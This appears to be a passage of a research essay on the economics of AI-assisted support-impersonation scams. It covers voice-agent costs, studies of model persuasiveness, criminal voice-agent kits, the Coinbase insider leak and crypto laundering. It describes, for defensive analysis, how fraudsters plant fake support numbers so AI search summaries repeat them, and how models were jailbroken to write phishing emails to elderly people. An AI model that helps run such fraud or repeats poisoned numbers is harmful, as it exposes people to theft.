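The agent succeeded in nine of 25 runs, or 36%, at an average cost of under $0.75 per success. The last three columns cover successful runs only. If a failed call costs as much as a successful one, the crypto transfer comes to $0.30 per success and the bank transfer to $12.55. The bank figure is based on a single call. Most of that call's cost came from the code of the bank's web pages, which the model had to read as text before it could click on anything.

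Many of the failures were transcription errors, such as a misheard username or password. The agent also made mistakes navigating the bank's website. In the one successful bank transfer, it failed five times on steps such as entering the amount or the date, and retried each time.

The test did not measure persuasion, as Fang and colleagues acknowledge. Their 36% is the success rate with people who have already decided to cooperate, while the share s in the profit equation must also account for people who become suspicious or hang up. But the figure is two years old and too low for current software. OpenAI advertises GPT-Live-1 as strong at recognising letters and digits, which the 2024 agent often got wrong. With GPT-6 Astra as its backend, GPT-Live-1 ranks first on Tau3, a test of spoken customer service that includes 97 banking tasks.

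### Current prices

GPT-Live-1 costs $0.05 a minute, or $3 an hour. OpenAI bills by the second for as long as the session is open, including silences and the time the backend spends working. The backend costs extra. In OpenAI's example, a 90-second call costs $0.075 for the voice and $0.02 for the backend. A ten-minute call in the same proportion would cost about $0.63, plus the phone line.

Only the few calls that reach a login require the expensive browser work. If that work cost $2.51 for each of the five payers in the invented campaign, as it did for the 2024 bank transfer, it would add $12.55 to the campaign's cost.

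Text is even cheaper. The list price of OpenAI's *GPT-Realtime-2.1 mini* is $0.60 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text input and $2.40 per million tokens of text output. Suppose the model has 1,000 tokens of instructions and sends 40 replies of 50 tokens, each to a message of 30 tokens. It has to process the whole conversation again before every reply, so the input adds up to about 104,000 tokens and the output to 2,000. The chat costs about 7 cents. A chat twice as long costs about 21 cents, because the model has to process more text for each later reply.

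A voice agent costs $3 an hour, which is close to an ordinary wage in some places. The TaskUs workers in India earned roughly $3 to $4 an hour. But the criminal pays a worker for the whole shift and an agent only for the minutes it spends on a call. If the worker talks for half the shift, an hour of conversation costs $6 to $8. The gap is wider for crews that want callers with a North American accent, and wider still for crews that put four people on a call, like the one KrebsOnSecurity described. An agent that talks and uses a browser does the work of the caller and the drainer, and probably that of the operator who moves the target between fake web pages.

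### Workers who cost less than a model

The best evidence on how criminals compare human workers with models comes from romance-baiting, a different kind of fraud. The scammer befriends or courts a victim by text for weeks, then steers them to a fake crypto investment platform. Criminal syndicates run much of this business from guarded compounds in Southeast Asia. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders between 2022 and 2025: 115 low-level scammers, most of them survivors of human trafficking, and 30 people in higher positions such as team leader, money launderer or AI specialist.

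The researchers mapped one division in Myanmar, with about 300 staff, in detail. About 87% of them made first contact with victims or built up their trust, working from playbooks and prepared messages. The other 13% managed the operation, ran its technology, laundered money, and took over from junior staff when it was time to ask a victim for large sums. The 87% figure comes from one division, but insiders from other compounds described the same split between junior and senior work.

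From late 2024 the researchers also asked about AI. All 34 people they interviewed in that period said they used ChatGPT every day. Workers pasted in a rough draft to improve its tone, had messages translated, or pasted in the victim's latest messages and received a suggested reply. A minority described trials in which one worker used a model to answer several victims at once. Nobody reported a model that ran the weeks of trust-building, or the whole fraud, without a person. (The paper also includes a seven-day experiment on whether people trust a model more than a human partner, which concerns persuasion more than cost.)

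Insiders said scam operations still used trafficked workers mainly because they were cheaper than access to a model. Gressel and colleagues nevertheless expect operations to automate every step but the last, because model prices are falling and police raids make it risky to hold many captive workers in large buildings. They think people will keep handling the last step, since a mistake there can waste weeks of work on a victim.

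Support scams differ from the text scams run from compounds, mostly in ways that favour the model. A compound worker can keep dozens of chats going at once, which spreads the cost of employing him, but a phone scammer can talk to only one customer at a time. The whole fraud may also be over in minutes. If an agent bungles the request for a login code, the criminal loses a lead and perhaps a ten-minute call, so he has less reason to reserve that step for his best people.

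Some support scams divide the work in a similar way. Police in West Bengal raided a fake Amazon and Apple support centre in September 2026, and IANS's *Bengal* (2026) reports that one group talked to the American victims while another handled the money. The police also found written scripts, and scripted work is among the easier kinds to give to a model.

### The campaign with a model on the phone

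The table below reruns the invented campaign and changes only who does the talking.

| Who talks | Cost per conversation (h) | Break-even yield | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person, half an hour at $10 an hour | $5.00 | $9.00 | $1,500 |
| A voice agent, half an hour | $1.50 | $5.50 | $3,250 |
| A voice agent, ten minutes | $0.50 | $4.50 | $3,750 |
| Free conversation | $0 | $4.00 | $4,000 |

With ten-minute calls, the break-even yield falls by half and profit rises two and a half times. Part of this comes from the shorter call, which would cost only $1.67 even if a person handled it. The scammers whom Miramirkhani and colleagues called took 17 minutes to name a price, and a voice agent would cost 85 cents for that time.

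Even if conversation were free, the profit would rise only to $4,000, because the criminal would still spend $4 on contacts to find each person who will talk. With ten-minute agent calls, contacts account for $2,000 of the $2,250 he spends. Any further gain has to come from cheaper contacts, better leads, more people who pay or a larger share kept after laundering.

The saving also lets the criminal use a less persuasive caller. If the agent persuades four people where a human caller would have persuaded five, the campaign still earns $2,550. If it persuades three, the campaign earns $1,350, slightly less than the human caller made.

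For the richest targets, the same reasoning instead favors human callers. At the average loss in the Brooklyn case, each conversation yielded about $960, so saving $4.50 on the call adds less than half a percent. An AI agent even 1% worse than a person at closing the theft would lose the criminal money. A crew with a list of wealthy Coinbase customers therefore has reason to keep good human callers as long as they are even slightly better, while a gang that sells $290 support packages has a strong reason to switch early.

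### More calls, at any hour, to smaller accounts

The table assumes 10,000 contacts throughout, but automating the calls also lets one criminal handle more people. Five hundred half-hour calls take one caller 250 hours, or more than six weeks of full-time work. A system running 30 calls at once would finish them in just over eight hours. To grow, a call centre staffed by people has to recruit, train and house more of them, any of whom might talk to the police.

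The agent can also answer at any hour, which matters most when the victim makes the call, for example after reading an alarming email late at night. A crew would have to keep someone awake or risk missing that call. The agent costs almost nothing while it waits, because the provider charges only for open sessions.

Gangs used to be limited to victims whose language their workers spoke. Compound workers told Gressel and colleagues that they used models to write to victims in Arabic, Cantonese, Spanish, Portuguese, French and Italian. Voice agents extend this to calls, so a gang can target the customers of a bank in a small country even though callers who speak the language are scarce.

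Smaller accounts also become worth a call. In the invented campaign, 1% of engaged people pay and the criminal keeps 60% of what they lose, so the yield per engaged person is 0.6% of the average loss. The campaign breaks even at an average loss of $1,500 with human callers and $750 with ten-minute agent calls. People with a few hundred dollars in a bank account or crypto wallet were partly protected because they were hardly worth the cost of a half-hour call from a person.

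All of these gains depend on finding more people to contact. A gang that calls everyone on its list in one day needs another list the next day.

### What criminals already use

Criminals can now buy voice agents as a finished product. *AI Meets Voice Phishing* (April 2026), from the email security company Abnormal AI, describes ATHR, a platform its makers sell on cybercrime networks for $4,000 plus 10% of the buyer's profits. The buyer sends an email that looks like a security alert and contains a phone number. When the target calls, the platform passes the call to a human operator or an AI agent. The AI agent poses as account security and follows a ten-part script that ends with a request for the target's six-digit login code. Fake login pages for eight companies, including Coinbase, Binance, Google and Microsoft, capture passwords during the call.

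In the profit equation, the $4,000 is part of the fixed costs F. Someone who ran the invented campaign on ATHR with 50-cent calls would keep $3,375 of each $3,750 after the 10% cut, and would earn back the $4,000 during the second batch of 10,000 contacts. Abnormal AI sells a defence against such emails, so it benefits if the threat looks serious. Its screenshots show a working product with 243 recorded interactions, but not how many of those an AI agent handled or how many ended in a theft.

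Group-IB, a cybersecurity company, found a similar system in Mexico. Balonx Sistema rents out a kit for robbing bank customers, at 3,000 pesos (about $170) a week for the basic plan. The same developers built a module called CallFlow, which phones people and holds the whole conversation as a bank representative named Carolina. It follows the three-part design, using commercial models for transcription, dialogue and speech, and can run 30 calls at once by default. Managers can listen in without the victim noticing. Group-IB counted more than 1,100 victims whose details the wider kit had collected since October 2025, but many or all of them may have entered their details on its fake web pages. The company also says most victims could not tell Carolina from a human, but it doesn't describe any test of this.

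Bank fraudsters could buy AI voices before either product went on sale. The GXC Team, a Spanish-speaking group that Group-IB uncovered in September 2023, sold AI voice calling along with copies of 36 Spanish banks' websites.

Other tools automate only part of the call. A service called p1bot, which costs $399 a month, lets an operator play AI-generated clips that sound like a bank's automated phone menu. Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover AI-powered vishing platform* reports these findings by Mirage Security, which found the service's code publicly accessible. The operator never has to speak, so his accent and nerves no longer matter, but he still has to choose each clip and follow each call, which limits how many victims he can handle.

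In other operations, people hold the conversations and AI helps with other tasks. The security company Rapid7 recovered the files of a crypto thief who sent targets fake support cases and followed up by phone. The files included about 885,000 phone numbers. *Crypto Scammer Uses Claude Code to Screen 100,000+ Phone Numbers* (Ticong, 2026) describes how the thief used a coding assistant from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, while sorting the numbers. The dialling was automatic, but human operators took the calls. Anthropic (2025) had already reported that fraudsters were using AI to profile victims, analyse stolen data and create false identities.

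Police cases from autumn 2026 still mostly involve people on the phone. Greek police broke up a gang whose callers posed as staff of phone, fibre and electricity companies. BANKWARS.GR's *Εξαρθρώθηκε εγκληματική οργάνωση που χρησιμοποιούσε ΑΙ για τηλεφωνικές απάτες* carries the police statement, which puts the gang's gains at more than €1 million. Human callers did the ordinary work. When a victim had doubts, the gang used AI to clone a relative's voice, so that the victim seemed to hear reassurance from someone they trusted.

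Police in Delhi arrested 11 people in September 2026 over a technical-support scam that allegedly took about a billion rupees from Americans. According to The Hitavada's *Delhi call centre duping US victims of around Rs 100 cr busted* (2026), the callers followed set scripts. Police also arrested 24 people at a West Bengal centre that allegedly took around 300 million rupees.

These sums may be one reason such centres have not hurried to replace their staff. The West Bengal figure is 12.5 million rupees for each person arrested, more than ten years' pay at the top TaskUs rate. The police did not say how long the centre had been running or how much its owners kept, but wages were probably a small part of the business. An owner in that position saves little by dismissing his callers, and gains more from an agent that takes the calls they have no time for, if it persuades people about as well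 as they do.

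## Whether models persuade better than human callers

In the invented campaign, replacing the human caller with a ten-minute voice agent raised the profit by $2,250. Persuading two more of the 500 engaged people to pay would raise it by $2,400, because the criminal keeps $1,200 from each payer. A rise of 0.4 percentage points in s, the share of engaged people who pay, is therefore worth about as much to him as the saving on labor. At the Brooklyn average loss, where the targets were richer, each extra payer would bring him $96,000 if he still kept 60% after laundering.

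Several research teams have compared language models with human persuaders, and the models usually did at least as well. Researchers can't defraud participants, so they measured less harmful outcomes, such as whether a participant installs an app or gives away a made-up password. The human persuaders were mostly crowd workers hired online, along with some debaters, fundraisers and university recruits.

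### A week of messages from a person and a model

Gressel and colleagues found one of the widest gaps in a model's favor in an experiment they ran alongside interviews with scam-compound insiders. They recruited volunteers around a university to text with two strangers, supposedly for a study of how people form relationships online. One stranger was a model, and the other was a person recruited from the same university and given six hours of training in scammers' methods. Participants wrote to each partner on WhatsApp for at least 15 minutes a day over seven days. The model ran inside a program that imitated the pace and untidiness of human texting.

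Of the 32 people who started, 22 finished. They then filled in three questionnaires about trust, and the model scored higher overall than the human (p = 0.007, so chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time). On the last day, the model and the human each asked participants to install an app. The model persuaded 46% of them (about ten people) and the human 18% (about four).

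Participants sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the model, and one called it "a very good listener". Some suspected that it was a machine, but nearly all of them soon dismissed the idea.

The gap in installations is six people. Even if the two partners were equally persuasive, a gap that size would appear by chance between 3% and 18% of the time, depending on how many participants installed both apps. The partners also recommended different apps, the human a puzzle game and the model a productivity tool. Both apps were harmless, so participants had little reason to refuse. Gressel and colleagues point out that, unlike their human partners, real scammers have months of practice and, in the compounds, a desperate motive to succeed.

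The model had a clear lead on emotional trust (p = 0.004), but its lead on reliability was not statistically significant (p = 0.076). Reliability matters more in support fraud, because a fake agent only needs to seem reliable to a frightened customer for ten minutes. The experiment is better evidence that a model can keep up a false identity, because a week of conversation offers many more chances to slip than one call does.

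### Calls that ask for a password

*On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues, 2024) describes the first large test of automated scam calls ("vishing" is short for voice phishing). A voice agent built from commercial parts phoned 240 people, who each played the secretary of an invented company and had a sheet of company information, some of it secret. Each participant took three calls, and in one of them the agent tried to get a secret out of them.

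In all, 124 people (52%) gave the secret away. The share was 77% among those the researchers had told only to be professional, and 33% among those who had heard that phone scammers had already hit the company.

Some participants got a scam call from a supposed IT support specialist who wanted the secretary's username and password. This version is the closest to support impersonation, and it worked least well. The published counts of failed calls imply that 35 of 80 people gave up the password, including 14 of the 20 who had no warning and six of the 20 who had the strongest warning. Part of the shortfall was technical, because the agent tended to interrupt people as they spelled something out.

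These rates can't be used as estimates of s. The passwords were fictional, so volunteers playing a helpful secretary lost nothing by disclosing them. Figueiredo and colleagues also had no human callers to compare with the agent. They did find that people don't have to mistake an agent for a human to obey it. Told afterwards that the caller was an AI, 82% of participants said they had noticed at once or within a few exchanges, yet more than half of all participants had disclosed the secret. Customers may be even less troubled by an AI caller today, now that real companies answer their phones with AI.

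Heiding, Verdun and colleagues (2026) tested six leading voice models on about 4,100 people in *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*. Their summary, *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*, reports that the better models, including those from Sesame and ElevenLabs, matched human callers in many of the experiments and sometimes beat them. Participants struggled to tell the AI callers from the human ones. For the most successful calls, up to 36% of participants would or might have fallen for the scam.

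The 36% figure counts both people who would have complied and people who only might have, and the wording suggests that participants were predicting their own behavior. Such predictions are a poor guide to what people do when a caller says their savings are at risk. The comparison between models and human callers is more reliable than the rate, because the same doubt applies to both. It supports the conclusion that the best voice models are as persuasive as people and the weaker models are less so.

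### Emails that start the conversation

Many support scams begin with a written message, and the evidence that models can match people at writing these is older than the evidence for calls. For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) sent phishing emails to 101 people, mostly recruited around universities, who had signed up to receive targeted marketing. Ordinary spam got 12% of its recipients to click a link, compared with 54% for an email by human experts, 54% for emails that a model researched and wrote by itself, and 56% for model-written emails that a person had checked.

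With about 25 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a real difference of 20 percentage points between the experts and the model. The experts also wrote one email for everybody, an invitation to join a research project, which suited a group of students but would suit a bank's customers badly. The model wrote each person a separate email for about four cents, work that took the researchers 34 minutes per person by hand.

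A year later, a follow-up study, *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025), sent 268 model-written emails to 108 volunteers from two seniors' groups in California, and 12 people clicked. Reuters' account of the test, *We set out to craft a phishing scam*, adds that only five of the nine different emails drew any clicks. The test included no human-written emails for comparison, so the 11% click rate shows that model-written emails work on some older people, but not that they work better than human-written ones. More recent research at Brigham Young University found that AI-generated scams fool more people than human-written ones, according to KSL's *AI is making spear phishing scams more successful, BYU research finds*.

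A click counts toward e in the profit equation, the share of contacted people who engage, and not toward s. If better emails doubled e in the invented campaign from 5% to 10%, the cost of finding each person willing to talk would fall from $4 to $2. The campaign would gain only if the additional people paid about as often as the others. They might pay less often, because Herley argues in his work on Nigerian scammers that a more convincing message also attracts people who become suspicious later.

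### Why the voice need not be cloned

Much public concern about AI fraud focuses on voice cloning, in which software copies a particular person's voice. In the usual method, according to the Senate Aging Committee (2026), one network extracts features such as tone and accent from a sample of the voice, often taken from a video on social media. A second network generates new speech with those features, and a third turns the result into sound. Vijay Balasubramaniyan, a voice-security executive quoted by AARP, the American organisation for people over 50, says a three-second sample is now enough.

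Voice cloning matters when the victim knows the voice, as in the Greek case where a gang imitated victims' relatives. A bank's customer does not know what the bank's security staff sound like, so a support impersonator can use any voice that sounds like a plausible call-centre worker. Figueiredo and colleagues used ready-made voices from a commercial library. The criminal does not need a recording of anyone, and a defence that looks for copies of a known person's voice has no original to compare the call against.

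Listeners are bad at recognising even these generic voices. Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (*Can You Tell It's AI?*, 2026) played 22 people 16 short openings of scam calls, half read by humans and half by commercial AI voices. The listeners were right 37.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Most of them took six of the eight AI clips for human and five of the eight human clips for AI. The sample is small. The clips also last only 10 to 15 seconds, and a longer call might give listeners more evidence.

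Whether the criminal picks a male or female voice may not matter much. *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more persuasive* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents phoned about 4,300 American adults and tried to change their views on spending on defense or aid to the poor. The voice's gender made no meaningful difference. Accent probably matters more. Bhatti and colleagues cite earlier research in which a caller's accent and apparent ethnicity affected how susceptible people were to phone scams. A model can supply the accent customers expect at no extra cost, whereas the crews who targeted Coinbase customers had to find callers who already had it.

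A voice agent can also stay polite for longer than a human caller. Some of the human scammers whom Miramirkhani and colleagues called turned rude when the researchers doubted them. A voice agent doesn't get tired or discouraged, and at five cents a minute it can keep answering objections.

Product knowledge also helps. Models have learned from large amounts of public text, so they can probably answer ordinary questions about how a well-known exchange or wallet works, which a newly hired caller would have to look up. But they also make things up. When one participant in the 2024 phone study asked whether the caller knew the chief executive's name, the agent invented one, and the participant hung up.

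Personal details make a stranger more believable. In the 2024 email study by Heiding and colleagues, a model searched public web pages and found accurate, useful information on 88% of participants. Among people who explained their reaction to an email, about 40% of those who got a model-written one said its personal content made them trust it, compared with about 20% of those who got one written by experts. On a support call, the comparable details are the customer's name, balance and recent transactions. A human caller with the same information can read it out too, so here the model mainly saves time.

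### How much a better talker adds

There is a good argument that none of this raises s by much. The caller in a support scam already has a strong story, because he claims to speak for the company and says the customer's money is about to disappear. Bhatti and colleagues note that a live call leaves little time to reflect, and they cite research in which people went along with scam calls even while voicing suspicion. In the Brooklyn case, the login codes that arrived just before the call helped make the story convincing. If people fall for the scam mainly because of the story, almost any competent caller would convince them, and greater skill would not keep the rest from hanging up.

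In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), models and people argued by text with British participants about policy. The models shifted opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the topics, prepared in advance and competed for cash bonuses. But the models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held a model to human speed and length, its lead over the debaters, who had by then been coached, disappeared.

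A phone call imposes a similar limit, because neither side can speak 294 words in much less than two minutes. The advantage may persist in text, and many crypto support scams reach people through Telegram or a chat window.

Yet the limited model still did as well as champion debaters. The coached debaters moved opinions by 9.7 points compared with a neutral chat, while ordinary people paid to persuade in an earlier round moved them by 4.7. Scripted call centres are staffed mostly by ordinary people. If the pattern carries over to fraud, a model at human speed would be roughly as persuasive as a gang's best caller and clearly more persuasive than its average one.

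The models' advantage in persuasion may not carry over to support fraud. The Hackenburg team found that it came mainly from giving more information. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. Support fraud is manipulation, and a customer who believes a thief is in their account does not weigh facts about wallet security.

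Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) tested deception directly in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. They paid people to take a quiz while a partner in a chat window, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human, steered them towards an answer. Human partners earned money for succeeding. When the partner pushed the wrong answer, quiz takers chose it 46% of the time with Claude and 35% of the time with a human. Some would have chosen the wrong answer unaided, so both rates overstate the persuasion. The gap was smaller when the partner pushed the right answer, at 89% with Claude and 85% with a human.

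Liu and colleagues think the model did better because it expressed more conviction, which would also help someone posing as a security officer. Its influence faded over the ten questions as people learned that it could be wrong, while the humans' influence did not. That fading would make a model less effective in a scam that lasts for weeks, but a support scam usually ends before the customer catches the caller in a lie.

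Hackenburg and colleagues also come closest to measuring the loss of real money. In their last study, a model raised more than three times as much for the charity Save the Children as professional canvassers did. The donors knew they were giving money away and the cause was real, so they had no fraud to detect. The canvassers also had to type, and the researchers did not slow the model down in this study.

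### What this does to the share who pay

The table applies the different findings to the invented campaign with ten-minute agent calls. The human caller in that campaign persuaded five of 500 people and earned $1,500.

| Agent's success compared with the human caller's | Where the ratio comes from | People who pay | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | The better voice models in the 2026 phone study | 5 | $3,750 |
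| 1.3 times | Wrong quiz answers, Liu and colleagues | 6.5 | $5,550 |
| 2.5 times | App installations, Gressel and colleagues | 12.5 | $12,750 |

For calls from strangers, the evidence best supports the view that models and human callers are equally persuasive. In experiments, a voice agent posing as IT support got some people to reveal a made-up password, and the better voice models did about as well as human callers in a scam test. Higher ratios of model to human persuasiveness come from typed conversations about a quiz and from a week of friendly texting, so applying them to a call from a fake bank is an inference. Those ratios could also be too low for a gang with unskilled callers, since the human partners in those studies had training or a cash incentive.

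Simulations cannot show whether models persuade people better than human callers do. In *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had eight models play both scammer and victim in 18,648 conversations. The scammer succeeded in about 4% to 5% of them, but the researchers warn against treating this as an estimate of how often real scams work, because the simulated victim is another language model.

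A field experiment could directly compare human callers with voice agents on people who are not role-playing. Medical Xpress' *Scam awareness found to be best defense for older adults* (2023) describes how a team led by Rush University in Chicago exposed 644 people, with an average age of almost 86, to a simulated government impersonation scam by post, email and phone. A live human agent made the calls. Researchers could repeat the test with a voice agent calling half of the people.

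Criminals can already compare AI callers with human ones, because they see who pays. Balasubramaniyan told AARP that his team had listened in on a West African scam call centre for years, and that in 2024 AI voices replaced the familiar voices of 12 employees. His company sells protection against fake voices, and he did not say how much the centre made. The owners may have found that the AI callers persuaded more people, or only that they persuaded enough people for less money.

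## Customer data, contact channels and cash-out

A gang using a voice agent still needs a list of customers, a phone number they will answer and a launderer. It has to buy or steal these, and good ones cost far more than assumed in the hypothetical campaign.

### The theft of Coinbase's customer records

Hackers bribed support agents at TaskUs, an outsourcing firm that had worked for Coinbase since 2017 and whose staff could see customers' accounts. Customers who are suing TaskUs allege that an employee in Indore, India, began selling customer records in September 2024 and recruited colleagues, including team leaders. According to *Suspect in Coinbase hack kept data for more than 10,000 customers* (Weiss, 2025), the alleged price was $200 per photo. The employee sometimes took 200 photos of customer accounts in a day, and her phone held data on more than 10,000 customers.

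At that rate, a support agent earned about ten days' pay for one photo and $40,000, or five to seven years' pay, for a day of 200 photos. TaskUs calls the allegations "entirely without merit" and says it found only two employees who stole customer data. In January 2025 it dismissed 226 people in Indore, and the plaintiffs say this was because it could not tell who was involved.

Brian Armstrong, Coinbase's chief executive, has said that gangs offered support agents much larger bribes, of about $250,000 each (quoted in Cluley, 2026, *Coinbase insider who sold customer data to criminals arrested in India*). A gang pays nothing unless an agent accepts, and Armstrong thought a thousand offers would find "one or two bad apples".

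In May 2025 the hackers tried to make money from the data a second time by demanding $20 million from Coinbase (about $290 for each of the 69,000 customers) not to publish it. Coinbase refused and offered $20 million as a reward for information leading to the hackers' arrest and conviction (Smith 2025, *Headaches at Coinbase*). In a regulatory filing, it gave a preliminary estimate of $180 million to $400 million for repairs and refunds, according to The Block's *Coinbase estimates $180M to $400M in costs tied to customer data breach*.

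Police in Hyderabad have since arrested a former Coinbase support agent. In August 2025 the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation's *MDL 3153 Transfer Order* (2025) combined the customers' lawsuits before Judge Edgardo Ramos in New York. A month later Ramos said that TaskUs would be a "major participant" in the case, according to Law360's *Estrada v. TaskUs, Inc* (2025). The panel was still adding suits in February 2026, when it sent him one from South Dakota.

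Coinbase has pushed for customers to take their claims to private arbitration instead, and at least one has won there. Ruffalo (2025), in *Award of Arbitrator*, ordered Coinbase to pay Ashok Maini about $330,000 for stolen crypto, $150,000 in further compensation, and legal fees. Maini lost the money in January 2024, eight months before the sales that the New York plaintiffs describe. Ruffalo still traced the theft to TaskUs. He relied on Maini's testimony that the thieves knew exactly the kinds of details listed in Coinbase's later breach notice, and on an expert who said those details could only have come from an insider. Coinbase had not investigated the theft, so it could offer no other explanation.

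This evidence is indirect and concerns a single theft, but an older case is similar. In *Baton v. Ledger SAS*, customers of the wallet maker Ledger sued over a 2020 data theft that they blame on two "rogue" TaskUs employees.

### What it is worth to know a balance

Stolen account details raise s, the share of engaged people who pay, partly because they let the caller answer a request for proof. Molly White, who writes about the crypto industry, quotes a complaint by a Coinbase customer named Spilker. He was suspicious of a caller and asked him to prove he worked for Coinbase, and the caller recited Spilker's transaction history.

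Knowing customers' balances also raises V, the average loss, because criminals can choose whom to call. Suppose a stolen list has 1,000 names, of whom 900 hold $500 each and 100 hold $50,000 each. A crew that calls only the richest 100 makes 90% fewer calls but still targets about 92% of the money, and the average balance per call rises from $5,450 to $50,000. Ruffalo concluded that thieves used Coinbase balances this way, and that the balances gave each record a price on a black market. He noted that Coinbase never explained why support staff needed to see them.

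If each photo showed one customer, the alleged cost per lead was $200, a thousand times the 20 cents in the invented campaign. A criminal who keeps 60% of the average Brooklyn loss earns $96,000 per theft, enough to buy 480 leads, so one theft per 480 customers would cover the cost of the data. In the invented campaign only one contact in 2,000 pays, so the stolen records had to produce thefts at least four times as often as an ordinary list to break even. With an average loss of $2,000, the criminal would earn $1,200 per theft, enough for only six leads, which would make this data unaffordable for the ordinary version of the fraud.

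The true price may have been lower. If one $250,000 bribe bought the 10,000 records on that phone, each cost $25. Either way, the data was probably cheap relative to the fraud it made possible. Coinbase's lowest cost estimate, $180 million, is about $2,600 per stolen record, though part of that sum covers repairs rather than refunds.

Criminals without a bribed insider can build a weaker version of the same list. A member of one phone-fraud ring told KrebsOnSecurity that its targets came mostly from a few crypto-related breaches, including those at the wallet maker Trezor in 2022 and 2024. The ring ran the names through tools called "autodoxers", which look up a person's address, employer and relatives and check whether their email address is linked to an account at an exchange. Some autodoxers also look up the value of the person's home and list the wealthiest people first. Home value is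 a poor guide to a person's crypto balance, since the owner of an expensive house may hold very little crypto.

A stolen customer list also loses value with use. Customers who have already had three calls from "Coinbase security" are presumably harder to fool, and Coinbase emailed everyone affected when it disclosed the breach. But transaction histories and home addresses stay useful to callers for years, because customers can't change them as easily as a password.

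### Calls, texts and replies

A call attempt costs little, but most people ignore unknown numbers. Scammers get around this by making a false number appear on the victim's screen. KrebsOnSecurity described a call that seemed to come from Apple's number. Persistence also helps. The billionaire Mark Cuban ignored several emails and calls that appeared to come from Google, then picked up because he thought they would not stop. The thieves took about $43,000.

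Texts cost less to send and reach more people. *Mass texts and EZ-Pass phishing* (Garcia, 2026) describes a campaign of false texts about unpaid road tolls that targeted millions of Americans. Criminals can buy ready-made kits for such texts with crypto. Fake bank alerts can also be sent by text, though the toll scams themselves aren't support impersonation. Garcia also reports that the Chinese networks behind many of these scams are less active around Chinese New Year and other holidays, which suggests that people still do much of the work.

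Wallet owners who ask for help on social media become leads for scammers at almost no cost, as in the experiment by Acharya and colleagues. Their number is limited, though, because a scammer can't make more customers lose access to their wallets on a given day.

Working phone numbers seem harder to replace than web pages. Miramirkhani and colleagues found more than five scam domains for each phone number, and *By Hook or by Crook* found nearly three. These ratios may partly reflect convenience, since one call centre can serve many pages. But a phone company that shuts down one number can still disable several websites at once.

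### When the victim makes the call

In the invented campaign, 19 of every 20 contacts fail, and the criminal pays for all of them. He avoids most of that waste if customers contact him. Someone who calls a support number has a problem, is ready to talk, and already believes that the person who answers works for the company, because they chose the number themselves. An impostor who phones a stranger has to create that belief in the first minute.

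Suppose a fake number brings in 500 callers at the same $4 each, and 2% of them pay instead of 1%. With ten-minute agent calls, the profit is $9,750, compared with $3,750 for the campaign that phones strangers. The doubled payment rate is an assumption, and the actual cost per caller could be higher or lower than $4.

Fake support numbers have long reached customers through copied websites, search adverts and ordinary search results. Since 2025 they have also turned up in AI-written search answers. The Washington Post reported in August 2025 on a man who searched Google for a cruise line's customer service number and called the one in the AI summary. An impostor answered and got his credit card details. In December 2025 the security company Aurascape described campaigns that had placed fake airline reservation numbers in Google's AI summaries and in answers from Perplexity, an AI search engine.

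An AI search engine finds web pages that match a user's question and writes its answer from them. If enough of those pages give the wrong phone number beside the company's name, the answer may repeat it. Fraudsters can cause this without access to the AI system or the real company's systems, by publishing their numbers on websites they have hacked and wherever the public can post, such as review sites and video descriptions.

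A list of links can also lead a customer to a criminal's number, but it shows the address of each site and usually includes the company's own. An AI summary may show only a number. Criminals' numbers in AI summaries also weaken the standard advice to look up the company's number and call back, because a customer who does so may reach the criminal.

The cases in both reports involved travel companies. The method doesn't depend on the industry, so it should also work for impersonating a bank or crypto exchange, unless the search company takes the phone numbers it shows from a verified source.

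### From a drained wallet to spendable money

A thief can move coins out of a victim's wallet in minutes, but most blockchains are public, so anyone can follow the coins from one address to the next. An exchange that recognises them as stolen can freeze them when they arrive.

Thieves therefore try to make the money hard to trace. Some swap one cryptocurrency for another through a service that collects little information about its customers. Others use mixers, which pool coins from many users and pay out different ones, hiding whose money went where. Some convert the money to Monero, a cryptocurrency that conceals senders, recipients and amounts. According to Maini's expert, the thief first sold twenty of Maini's cryptocurrencies for dollars inside the Coinbase account and bought ether with the proceeds. The thief then laundered the ether through three overseas services, whose records are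 hard for an American investigator to get.

The last step is to exchange clean-looking crypto for cash or bank money, and thieves often pay a specialist to do it. The IRS's *Cryptocurrency money launderer pleads guilty to RICO conspiracy* (2025) describes one such specialist, Kunal Mehta, who charged 10% to turn crypto into cash and 10% to send wire transfers through his shell companies. He worked for a ring of mostly 18- to 20-year-olds that stole more than 4,100 bitcoin, then worth $263 million, from one victim in Washington, DC. He admitted laundering at least $25 million.

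The ring had used mixers, chains of pass-through wallets and Monero, but SC Media reports that the ring's mistakes let investigators connect the money to the thefts. By December 2025 nine defendants had pleaded guilty, according to The Block's *22-year-old pleads guilty to money laundering for $263 million crypto syndicate* (2025).

Larger laundering networks offer the same service to anyone. The crypto-tracing company Chainalysis estimates that criminals laundered more than $82 billion in crypto in 2025, up from $10 billion in 2020, and that Chinese-language networks handled $16.1 billion of the 2025 total. That total covers all kinds of crime, and support fraud is only a small part of it.

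According to a Chainalysis chapter reprinted by Asia Times, these networks advertise on the messaging app Telegram through "guarantee" platforms, which hold the customer's money until the launderer delivers. Some recruit people who rent out their own bank or exchange accounts. Others sell stolen crypto at a discount to buyers who accept the risk that it will be frozen. In late 2025, the discount sellers took an average of 1.6 minutes to clear transfers of more than $10,000, while the rented-account networks still moved money by hand.

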